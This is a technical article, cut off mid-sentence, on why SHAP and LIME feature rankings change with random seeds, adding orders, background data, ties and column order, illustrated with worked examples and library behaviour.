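# Order dependence and instability in SHAP and LIME feature rankings

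## What do SHAP and LIME compute, and when is a ranking unstable?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are widely used methods for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. For a given prediction, each method assigns every input feature a number, called its attribution, that represents the feature's contribution to that prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

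A bank might use a model to predict an applicant's probability of default from details such as loan size, savings and credit history. If the bank rejects an applicant, she may want to know which features drove the decision. The model may contain hundreds of decision trees or millions of learned weights, so nobody can read the answer directly from it. Instead, SHAP or LIME computes attributions for the features, software ranks the features by the absolute size of their attributions, and the top of that ranking becomes the answer.

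Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools. Twenty-one described the set of top features as "the most critical piece of information" they rely on, and 18 also looked closely at the order of those features. One of them often checks whether salary outranks credit score in loan approvals. However, the ranking can change even when nothing about the prediction has changed.

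### The additive form and the Shapley value

Both methods are local: the explanation concerns one applicant, and a feature that matters across the whole loan book may count for little in her case. Both are also model-agnostic in their general form, which means that they need only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. (Some SHAP variants give up this generality for speed, notably those for decision trees.)

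The explanation itself has an additive form, a baseline plus one attribution per feature:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is known and 0 when it is absent, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the baseline, which in SHAP is the model's expected output before any feature is known. Suppose the baseline risk of default is 20 percent, and the attributions are +18 points for loan size, +9 for savings and −5 for credit history. Added to the baseline, they give a predicted risk of 42 percent. SHAP requires this sum to match the model's output exactly, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The ranking ignores the signs of the attributions, so it places loan size first, savings second and credit history third without showing that credit history lowered the predicted risk.

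To find the attributions SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features treated as known while the rest are treated as absent, and the value function $v(S)$ gives the model's expected output when only that coalition's features are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

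$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the jump in expected output when feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is a weight. If we make the features known one at a time, there are $d!$ possible adding orders, and the weight is the share of them in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, the jump from the empty coalition gets weight 1/3, the jumps from the two single-feature coalitions get 1/6 each, and the jump from the coalition of both others gets 1/3.

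*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a small example. A decision tree scores the risk of a disease from two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. The score is 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise (a logical AND). The four combinations of symptoms are equally common in the data, so the expected score with nothing known is 80/4 = 20. If we know only that the patient has a fever, there is a one-half chance of a cough, so the expected score is 40. It is also 40 if we know only that the patient has a cough. If we know that the patient has both, it is 80.

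| Adding order | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 |

Whichever symptom is added second gets twice as much credit as the first, because the AND gives its full score only when both conditions are met. Averaging over both orders gives each symptom 30 points, which add to the baseline of 20 to make the score of 80. Lundberg and colleagues also showed this tree to 34 people, who were not selected for machine learning expertise, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common choice was an equal split, though some people gave more to fever, which the tree tests first.

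With two features, the sum has two terms. For $d$ features, each feature's sum covers $2^{d-1}$ coalitions, or 32,768 for a credit table with 16 features, so general-purpose tools usually estimate it. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions.

### What stands in for an absent feature

A trained model cannot usually accept a blank where the savings figure should be. SHAP fills the gap from a background dataset, a collection of rows that the analyst supplies, often a sample of the training data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To value the coalition that contains only payment history, the program keeps "good", copies savings and loan size from a background row, and runs the model on this composite person. It repeats the step for every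 background row and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ contains the applicant's values for the known features, and $Z$ is a row from the background dataset. With 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials, each coalition requires 100 model evaluations.

The choice of background rows can decide the ranking. In the fever and cough example, the background was, in effect, four people with one of each combination of symptoms. If we replace them with one person who has both symptoms, two who have only a cough, and one who has neither, the baseline is still 20, because one person in four has both. But knowing that the patient has a fever now raises the expected score to 60, because three of the four people cough, while knowing that the patient has a cough leaves it at 20, because only one of the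 four has a fever. Fever gets 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, an average of 50. Cough gets 0 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 10. The two features tied under the original background, although the tree, patient, baseline and final score were the same.

Both results are valid, because the two backgrounds define different estimands, meaning the exact quantities an analyst sets out to estimate. If the analyst instead wants the whole training set as background but draws 100 rows from it at random to save time, the estimand stays the same and the differences between draws are estimation error. Much of the dispute over unstable rankings is about whether they reflect different estimands or estimation error.

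The formula above, known as interventional SHAP, fills in absent features from the background regardless of the known ones. It can pair a very low income with an enormous loan, a combination the bank may never have seen. The main alternative, the conditional value function, averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. This keeps the composites realistic but requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two agree in general only when the features are independent. They conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices of this kind, and that anyone who publishes a ranking should state them.

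### LIME in outline

LIME instead generates artificial applicants by perturbing the features (5,000 by default for tabular data, according to the package's documentation) and runs the model on each. It weights each artificial applicant by proximity to the real one, then fits a surrogate model, usually linear, that approximates the original most closely where the weights are high. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions, which the package returns in decreasing order of absolute size. The explanation has the same additive form as SHAP's, but Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weighting does not recover the Shapley values, so the sum need not equal the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues described their method as "fairly robust to sampling noise", reasoning that distant samples get little weight. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*,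 call it unstable by design, since each run generates different samples and therefore fits a different surrogate.

### Four tests that share the name "stability"

Authors use "stability" and "robustness" for at least four different tests, and a method can pass one and fail another.

The simplest test for instability is to rerun the explainer on a frozen model with the same applicant and settings, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws. Hwang and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom a neural network trained on German credit data confidently classifies as a bad risk. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run of the same pipeline ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest. The two top-three lists have no feature in common, even though the model's prediction is the same.

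In a column-order test, the analyst rearranges the table's columns, for example by moving savings from third place to first, and adjusts the model's input so that the model still receives savings as its third input. Every applicant gets the same prediction as before. The model stays frozen here too, because retraining on the rearranged table may produce a different model, and the test would then no longer isolate the explainer.

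Retraining the model can also change the ranking, because two training runs can give equally accurate models that rely on different features. The new ranking may then be a correct account of a new model. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) compared four types of model, trained on data from 1,500 people to recognise past heart attacks. The paper reports that accuracy was comparable and the top three features agreed, but also that body mass index came last in two of the SHAP rankings, seventh in another and third in the fourth. That third place is hard to reconcile with agreement on the top three. These rankings also summarise many predictions, so they give little evidence of how much SHAP would vary for one person and one model.

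Lastly, one can change the input slightly, for instance by raising the applicant's income a little, and check that the explanation hardly changes. Vascotto and colleagues call this robustness. A failure is hard to interpret, because the model itself may behave differently for the altered applicant.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, calls two of these properties consistency (stable results across repeated evaluations) and continuity (similar results on similar inputs). *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) makes the same distinction, using five explanations of one document for consistency and explanations of five altered versions for continuity. Consistency has had little attention. Only two of the 41 groups of measures in *Unifying VXAI* address it directly,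 compared with 18 for fidelity, which is whether an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning.

Reruns and column order are the main subject here. In both cases, the model's function and the applicant stay the same, so a change in the ranking cannot reflect a change in how the model reached its decision. The same is true when two decision trees are arranged differently but compute the same function.

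### Measuring the change in a ranking

Suppose two runs rank five features for one applicant as follows.

- Run A: loan size, duration, savings, credit history, age
- Run B: loan size, savings, credit history, duration, age

Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the share of the first $k$ features that both lists contain. The top three features in runs A and B have loan size and savings in common, so the overlap is 2/3. Top-k Jaccard distance divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets, then subtracts the result from 1. The two runs' top threes contain four distinct features (loan size, duration, savings and credit history) and share two, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. For $k = 3$, the distance can take only four values: 0 when the sets are identical, 0.5 when one feature differs, 0.8 when two differ, and 1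 when they share no features, as in Alice's case.

Spearman correlation uses the whole list. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum D_i^2 / \bigl(d(d^2-1)\bigr)$, where $D_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moved. Duration moved two places, and savings and credit history each moved one, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Rank-biased overlap also uses the whole list but gives more weight to the top. It computes the overlap of the first one, first two, first three features and so on, then averages these figures with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step down. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that a small $p$, or persistence, puts almost all the weight on the first places, while a large one spreads it out. Hwang and colleagues set $p = 1 - 1/d$, which is 0.8 here. Their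 version of the formula gives runs A and B a score of 0.88, where 1 means identical.

The measures can disagree about which change is serious, as a few other rearrangements of run A show.

| Change to run A | Spearman correlation | Top-3 Jaccard distance | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd swap | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3rd and 4th swap | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 4th and 5th swap | 0.90 | 0 | 0.97 |
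| 2nd falls to 4th (run B) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

If the top two features swap places, an applicant would surely notice, but the Jaccard distance stays at zero because the set of top features is the same. Spearman correlation changes only as much as it would if the bottom two features swapped. Studies that report only one of these measures may therefore differ on how stable the same explanations are.

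Fever and cough both scored exactly 30, but a program that prints a ranked list must still put one of them first. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by an arbitrary fixed rule inflates the similarity of two rankings, because tied items then appear in the same order in both, while breaking them at random adds noise. Near-ties are also a problem, because every measure in the table ignores the size of the attributions. A swap between features at 0.051 and 0.049 counts as much as a swap between features at 0.30 and 0.01.

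## If Shapley values average over all orders, how can the adding order matter?

The adding order cannot affect an exact Shapley value. A credit table with 16 features has 16! adding orders, about 21 trillion, and the Shapley value of savings is the average of its jumps over all of them. Every order counts equally in that average, so it makes no difference how the analyst numbers the features or where a program starts. The jump when savings joins depends only on which features are already known, not their order, so the program can compute the average from 65,536 coalitions without listing every order.

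The order matters when a program uses only some of the possible orders. Checking the total won't reveal this, because the changes from adding each feature in any single order always sum to the difference between the baseline and the model's output. An explanation built from one order therefore satisfies local accuracy just as well as one built from all 21 trillion.

### Break Down: a single order

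Break Down, which Staniak and Biecek introduced in 2018, fixes the features' values one at a time in a single order and attributes to each feature the resulting change in the model's prediction. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) applied it to a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. They explained the prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class, to whom the model gave a 96 percent chance of survival.

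| Method | Age | Sex | Ticket class | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down: sex, class, age | +0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 | age, sex, class |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | +0.27 | −0.19 | +0.48 | class, age, sex |
| SHAP | +0.41 | −0.09 | +0.24 | age, class, sex |

Each row has the same total, apart from rounding, but ticket class ranks last in one Break Down ranking and first in the other, and its sign changes. Most second-class passengers were adults, so when the boy's age is unknown, his second-class ticket lowers his expected survival by 6.6 points. Once his age is known, the same ticket raises it by 48 points, because he is now compared with other children, most of whom travelled in third class.

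Age contributes 81.2 points when it is added after ticket class and 26.6 when it is added before, a difference of 54.6. Ticket class also contributes 54.6 points more when it is added after age. This difference is the interaction between the two features, the part of the prediction that appears only when both are known, and all of it is credited to whichever feature is added later.

Gosiewska and Biecek prove that the Shapley value is the average of the Break Down attributions over all orders. They also suggest explaining the prediction with each of a set of random orders (100 in their example) and plotting the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty, for SHAP as well as Break Down. This spread overstates the uncertainty in SHAP values, because it comes from interactions in the model and does not shrink as more orders are drawn, whereas the error in the average does.

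Interactions are common enough for this to matter. In the same paper, Gosiewska and Biecek searched for them in 50 predictions from each of 28 datasets, and their tables show at least one in 715 of the 1,400 random forest explanations. In the text, they put the share across all four model types at about 71 percent, but the tables add up to 36 percent. The method also falsely reported interactions in 15 percent of explanations of models that were additive by construction, which they attribute to correlations in the data.

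### Sampling orders at random

Permutation sampling draws $M$ orders at random instead of using all of them, records every feature's jump in each order, and averages each feature's jumps. Jansma (2026) explains in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* that the estimate is unbiased and has variance $\sigma_i^2/M$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s jump across orders. Using four times as many orders therefore halves the typical error. If the model is additive, each feature's jump is the same in every order, so a single order gives the exact Shapley value.

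The attributions still add up exactly for any $M$, so if one feature gets too much credit, others must get too little, which is bad for a ranking. In the fever and cough example, each order gives one symptom 20 and the other 40, so an odd number of random orders can't produce the exact tie. With 11 orders, the closest possible result is 29.1 against 30.9, and chance decides which symptom ranks higher.

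Jansma also gives a sufficient sample size. Let $r$ be the most that any feature's jump can vary from one order to another. All $d$ estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of their exact values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$M \ge \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

If no feature's jump varies by more than 20 percentage points in the 16-feature credit table, 1,293 random orders are enough to get every attribution within one point of its exact value with 95 percent probability. This requires evaluating at most 19,397 of the 65,536 coalitions. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer orders will often be enough. Even when every attribution is within one point, two features whose exact values are less than two points apart can be ranked in the wrong order.

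### Forward, then in reverse

PermutationExplainer, part of the shap package, pairs each random order with its reverse. For example, it might add loan size, savings and then credit history, then start again from nothing and add them in reverse. Each feature's attribution is the average of the two changes in the model's output when that feature is added. According to the SHAP documentation, one pass in both directions gives exact values for models with interactions between at most two features, and further random passes improve the estimates for other models. One pass over 16 features with 100 background rows takes up to 3,400 model evaluations. The package's older `shap_values` function makes ten passes by default.

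To see why one pass can be enough, we can split the value function into separate contributions:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

Here $m(T)$ is the output that appears only when every feature in $T$ is known. In the fever and cough example, the baseline is 20, each symptom adds 20 on its own, and the pair adds another 20, for a total of 80.

In any one order, all of $m(T)$ goes to the last member of $T$ to be added. Each member is last in an equal share of all orders, so the Shapley value divides $m(T)$ equally among them. A forward-and-reverse pass gives half of $m(T)$ to the member added last in the forward order and half to the member added first, because that member is last in the reverse order.

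| Features in the interaction | Exact shares | Shares from one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 |

A pair of features has only a first and a last member, so the division is exact. Fever and cough each get their own 20 points plus half of the shared 20, for a total of 30. When three or more features interact, those in the middle of the order get nothing from the interaction.

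Pairing each order with its reverse removes more than the two-way errors. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) splits any value function into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement (all the features outside it), and an odd part, which changes sign between them. It proves that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. The even part cancels over a forward-and-reverse pass because adding a feature changes it by equal and opposite amounts in the two directions. Only the odd part remains to be estimated, and its errors begin with interactions among three features.

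### A three-way AND

Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 if the loan is large, savings are low and the credit history is poor, and 0 otherwise. The applicant meets all three conditions, and the background dataset is a single person who meets none. The value function is 1 when all three features are known and 0 for every other coalition. The features play identical roles, so each has an exact Shapley value of 1/3.

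When features 1, 2 and 3 are added in that order, the output stays at 0 until feature 3 is added, so feature 3 gets the full credit of 1. In the reverse order, feature 1 is added last and gets the full credit. Averaging the two orders gives features 1, 2 and 3 credits of 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

| Pass | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) and reverse | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (2, 1, 3) and reverse | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
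| (1, 3, 2) and reverse | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average of the three passes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An applicant who saw only the first pass would conclude that her savings played no part in the decision. If she saw only the second, she would conclude the same about her loan size. If a program added features only in the order of the table's columns, that order would determine which feature received zero credit.

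Averaging removes the error once each feature has been in the middle equally often. The six possible orders form three forward-and-reverse pairs, each with a different feature in the middle, so three passes that cover all three pairs give exact values here. Random passes only approach that balance. Ten passes can't reach it because ten is not divisible by three, and the closest attributions they can give are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. After ten random passes, the standard error of each attribution is about 0.075, which is large relative to the true value of 0.33.

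Pairing still helps here, since twenty independent random orders, which take about as much computation as ten passes, would give a standard error of about 0.105. Jansma shows that pairing reduces the variance only if a feature's forward and reverse jumps are negatively correlated, and can increase it if they are positively correlated. The correlation is negative in the three-way AND because a feature that comes last in one direction cannot also come last in the other.

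The single background person makes this an extreme case. If half of the background meets each condition, independently of the others, the exact values are about 0.292 each. One pass then gives 0.3125 to the features at the ends and 0.25 to the one in the middle. The numbers are much closer, but the middle feature still ranks last.

The analyst can also use this to test for interactions among three or more features. If a feature's attribution changes between passes while the background rows are fixed, the feature must belong to such an interaction. An unchanged attribution does not rule one out, because a few passes may agree by chance.

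### Permutation and kernel versions compared

The shap manual had included the claim about two-way interactions for years, but Mayer and Wüthrich could find no published proof, so they gave one in *Shapley Values* (2025). They also proved that KernelSHAP, which uses a weighted regression, is exact for models with at most two-way interactions if it samples each coalition together with its complement and the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the regression. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) later extended the KernelSHAP result to all models, showing that KernelSHAP with this paired sampling gives the same estimates as a regression that includes every two-way interaction.

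The two versions differ when a model is simple in one part and complicated in another. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if the value function is a sum of blocks, with no interactions between features in different blocks, the permutation version gives each block the correct total from a single order, even without its reverse. If a block has at most two-way interactions, one forward-and-reverse pass also gives every feature in it its exact Shapley value, however complicated the other blocks are. Mayer and Wüthrich show by counterexample that paired KernelSHAP has neither property.

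One of their examples has five features. Features 1 and 2 form a block with only a two-way interaction, and features 3, 4 and 5 form a block with a three-way interaction.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| One forward-and-reverse pass | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 |

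The first two attributions are exact, and the other three add up to the correct total of 0.272. But feature 4 has risen from fourth place to second, above feature 1, so a feature can be ranked wrongly even when its own attribution is exact. KernelSHAP, with 100 paired samples, got feature 1's attribution wrong as well, at −0.859.

This does not make the permutation version better overall. In a ten-feature test, Mayer and Wüthrich found that it had smaller errors than KernelSHAP for the same number of samples. But each of its samples is a whole pass, which they count as 20 evaluations of the value function, while a paired KernelSHAP sample needs two. When they adjusted for this difference, KernelSHAP had smaller errors. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared permutation sampling with LeverageSHAP, a KernelSHAP variant that samples coalitions differently, giving each method about 100 evaluations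 per feature. Permutation sampling had between 3 and 16 times the mean squared error of LeverageSHAP on all eight tasks.

### Leaving out orders on purpose

In all these cases, the missing orders cause estimation error. An analyst may also exclude orders deliberately, and then the estimand itself changes. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, replace the equal average over orders with a weighted one:

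$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is an adding order, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in it, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. In the version meant to highlight root causes, orders that place an effect before its known cause get weight zero, and the remaining orders get equal weight.

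Suppose that two features completely determine each other, so that knowing either is as good as knowing both. The ordinary Shapley value must split the credit equally between them, because its symmetry axiom requires equal credit for features that make the same contribution to every coalition. Frye and colleagues argue that if the first feature causes the second, an analyst may reasonably want to give the first all the credit. Dropping symmetry allows this, and the attributions still add up to the model's output. The argument relies on the conditional value function.

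Asymmetric Shapley values, which average over only some of the orders, were tested on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race had to come before the other eight features, which leaves one order in 495. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value when averaged over many predictions, but the largest asymmetric one. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so when it is added before them, it gets the credit for what it reveals about them.

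The opposite order can test for discrimination. In simulated college admissions, Frye and colleagues made women more likely to apply to the more competitive department, then added department before gender. Gender's attribution was zero when department choice explained the whole admissions gap, but not when men also benefited from referrals missing from the data. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases.

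The main objection is that an order meant to favour root causes can favour their effects instead when features interact. When two features carry the same information, the first one added gets the shared credit, but when they interact, the later one gets the credit for the interaction, as ticket class did on the Titanic. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an outcome that is the product of two independent variables, each with a mean of zero. Both matter equally, but the second one added gets all the credit. The paper concludes that the method is not always reliable for finding root causes, and suggests using it with generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature and so limit such interactions.

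*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) shows that a causal link with no effect can also change asymmetric Shapley values. In its example, the model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". For a prediction of 1, each feature's ordinary Shapley value is 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first feature causes the second with a strength of zero, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even though the data and the model are unchanged.

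Their alternative keeps all the orders and puts the causal knowledge into the value function, which becomes the expected output if someone set the known features to their values. Setting the season would then change the expected temperature, but not the other way round. They compared the methods on two days of bike rentals in Washington, one in October and one in December, both at about 13 degrees. Interventional SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, asymmetric values gave most weight to the season, and causal Shapley values gave credit to both features. Heskes and colleagues accept that an asymmetric version may be preferable when the causes follow a clear order in time.

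The R and Python package *shapr* (2025) implements both approaches, with the user supplying a full or partial causal order. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong order would cancel the benefits, and advise having a subject expert verify it. Two analysts who disagree about whether education comes before occupation can get different rankings for the same model and applicant, and more sampling will not remove the difference.

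## Does rearranging the columns of the table change the explanation?

Rearranging the columns can change a SHAP or LIME ranking even when the model and the random seed stay the same. In most cases, though, a new seed would cause the same kind of change.

In the three-way AND, one forward-and-reverse pass gave zero credit to whichever feature came in the middle of the adding order. If the explainer identifies features by column number, the seed determines the order of the column numbers, and the table determines which feature each number stands for. Suppose the bank moves savings from the second column to the first.

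| Order drawn (column numbers) | Zero credit when the columns are loan size, savings, credit history | Zero credit when the columns are savings, loan size, credit history |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1 | Savings | Loan size |
| 2, 1, 3 or 3, 1, 2 | Loan size | Savings |
| 1, 3, 2 or 2, 3, 1 | Credit history | Credit history |

Rearranging the columns while keeping the same seed has a two-thirds chance of moving the zero to another feature. Across many seeds, though, each feature gets zero about a third of the time in either arrangement.

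### How LIME and KernelSHAP assign their draws

LIME's source code assigns random draws to columns by position. In the copy of its tabular module on Hugging Face, all the draws come from one stream. By default, the program divides each numerical feature into quartiles, then goes through the columns from left to right and draws a quartile (or a category, for a categorical feature) for each of the 5,000 artificial applicants. The first column uses the first 5,000 draws, the second column the next 5,000, and so on. If savings moves from third place to first, it gets the draws that the first column had before. With the quartiles turned off, the program fills a table of random numbers row by row, and each column still gets the numbers at its own position.

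KernelSHAP draws coalitions instead of feature values. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes the procedure in version 0.46.0 of the Python package. The program starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and includes all of them, one size at a time, for as long as its budget allows. It draws each remaining coalition by first drawing a size, then choosing uniformly among the coalitions of that size.

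According to SHAP's documentation, the default budget is 2,048 plus twice the number of features, or 2,080 for the 16-feature credit table. Under Olsen and Jullum's rule, this covers all 272 coalitions of one, two, 14 or 15 features and leaves 1,808 random draws. A table with 11 features has only 2,046 coalitions apart from the empty and the full one, so the default budget covers them all and there are no random coalitions for a column move to change. A notebook in SHAP's documentation also describes the method as exact when there are few features.

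To draw a coalition of size $z$, the R package kernelshap picks $z$ column numbers from 1 to $p$, where $p$ is the number of features (*utils kernelshap*). The Python package also stores coalitions as arrays with one column per feature, so a fixed seed should select column positions there too.

### Why the distribution stays the same

Let $E(f, x, U)$ be the attributions that an explainer computes for model $f$ and applicant $x$ from random draws $U$, which are arranged by column. Let $P$ rearrange the columns, and let $f_P$ be the same model adjusted to accept the new arrangement, so that $f_P(Px) = f(x)$. If the explainer's arithmetic treats all columns alike, then

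$$P^{-1}E(f_P, Px, U) = E(f, x, P^{-1}U)$$

The left side is the explanation of the rearranged table, with each attribution mapped back to its original feature. The right side is an explanation of the original table with the random draws swapped among its columns. If the swapped draws are as likely as the original ones, both column orders give the same distribution of attributions over seeds.

LIME's draws meet this condition because they are independent and the program converts each column's random numbers into quartiles by the same rule. KernelSHAP's draws meet it because every coalition of a given size is equally likely, however the analyst numbers the features. So the move doesn't change the average attribution of savings, its spread, or the share of seeds that rank it first. An analyst therefore can't make the explanation more stable by rearranging the columns.

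A single comparison with a fixed seed can still understate the instability. When the savings column moves from third position to first in LIME, the first three columns exchange their quartile draws and the other 13 keep theirs. The two explanations therefore share much of their randomness, so the ranking may change less than it would with a new seed.

### Ties and feature selection

The argument fails if the explainer does not treat all columns alike, most simply when features tie. If fever and cough tie and the program leaves tied features in table order, fever ranks first only because its column comes first. Rerunning the program with different seeds would never reveal the problem, because every seed gives the same ranking, but swapping the two columns would always reverse their ranks.

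LIME has two rules of this kind. In the copy of its source code on uithub, the last step sorts features by absolute weight with Python's standard sorting function, which leaves features with equal weights in their existing order. The other rule applies during feature selection, where LIME uses forward selection if the analyst asks for six features or fewer. It first fits a one-feature surrogate to each column in turn and keeps the feature that fits best. It then tries each remaining feature alongside those already chosen, adds the best one, and repeats this until it has enough. A later column replaces the current best only if its score is strictly higher, so the earliest column is chosen in a tie.

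Exact ties should be rare with 5,000 random samples. They can occur if the model gives every artificial applicant the same output, because all columns then fit equally well. Unless rounding errors break the tie, LIME would select the first six columns in the table and present them as the explanation.

When more than six features are requested, LIME instead fits one surrogate to all the columns and keeps the features with the largest weights. The default for tables is ten features. Asking for the top five may therefore give different features from the first five on the default list, even with the same samples.

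Selection also magnifies small differences. In forward selection, each choice depends on the earlier ones, so a slight change in the draws can alter the first choice and then the rest of the list. KernelSHAP also selects features. Since SHAP version 0.47.0, it has kept ten by default, chosen with a lasso, a regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero. In the 16-feature credit table, at least six features therefore get an attribution of exactly zero. A feature near the cut-off can drop to zero after either a column move or a change of seed, so selection raises both the column effect and the noise floor. The features at zero are exactly tied, so their order in the ranking doesn't reflect the model.

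The package version also matters because the default changed. Olsen and Jullum examined the last series before the change. SHAP's *Release notes* date version 0.51.0 to March 2026 and list 0.52.0 after it. Two analysts who accept the defaults may run different selection steps if their versions differ.

### Columns in the wrong order

Rearranging the table without adjusting the model's input is a simple mistake that can cause a much larger change. In *LightGBM predict on Pandas DataFrame*, Płoński (2025) trained a model with LightGBM, a library for ensembles of decision trees. The target was three times feature 1 minus twice feature 2, plus noise, and feature 3 had no effect. When Płoński reversed the columns of the test data, LightGBM 4.6.0 raised no error, but the first prediction changed from 1.07 to 5.35 and the third from −6.05 to 1.02.

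The model had used the values of feature 3 as if they were feature 1's. An explanation of these predictions would credit feature 3 with the effect of feature 1, and the attributions would still add up to the model's output because that output contains the same error. The error is in the pipeline, so averaging over seeds would only make the explanation of the wrong prediction more precise.

A random forest from scikit-learn, another widely used library, stopped with an error in the same test. LightGBM does too if the user sets `validate_features=True`. However, these checks compare column names, and LIME sends the model an array without names, so it is safer to confirm that the prediction being explained is the one the bank issued.

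Column order often changes by accident. In *Order of features for model tuning and fitting*, a post on the XGBoost forum, a user found that a scikit-learn preprocessing function changed the column order when it passed some columns through untouched. *Silent Killer?*, a post on the forum of the deep learning library fastai, describes a data-loading function that silently reordered the features. The user who posted it ran into the problem after extracting a model to explain with SHAP.

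### Retraining on the rearranged table

If the bank retrains the model after moving the columns, the model itself may change. A random forest typically considers a random subset of features at each split, and a neural network starts from random weights. If the training program assigns these draws by position, moving the savings column changes the draws that feature gets, even with the same seed. By the reseeding argument, the move then acts like training with another seed, as long as training treats columns alike.

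Ties can again change the explanation. A notebook on nbviewer trains two scikit-learn decision trees on the same data with different seeds. For one input, both trees predict 100 from a baseline of 50, but SHAP gives the two features 32.5 and 17.5 points for one tree and the reverse for the other, because the trees split on the features in a different order. Rearranging the columns could cause the same reversal if the training program broke such ties by column number.

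In *Observation on Feature Order Sensitivity in Machine Learning Models*, a Wolfram forum post, Wagner trained two random forests on the same 100 simulated rows, one with feature x first and the other with feature y first. The two models seldom gave exactly the same prediction. Wagner did not train several models on one arrangement with different seeds, so the difference may come partly or wholly from ordinary variation in training. A setting that reduces automatic preprocessing seemed to remove the difference, which suggests that the preprocessing, not the forest, may be the cause.

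### When position is part of the input

The
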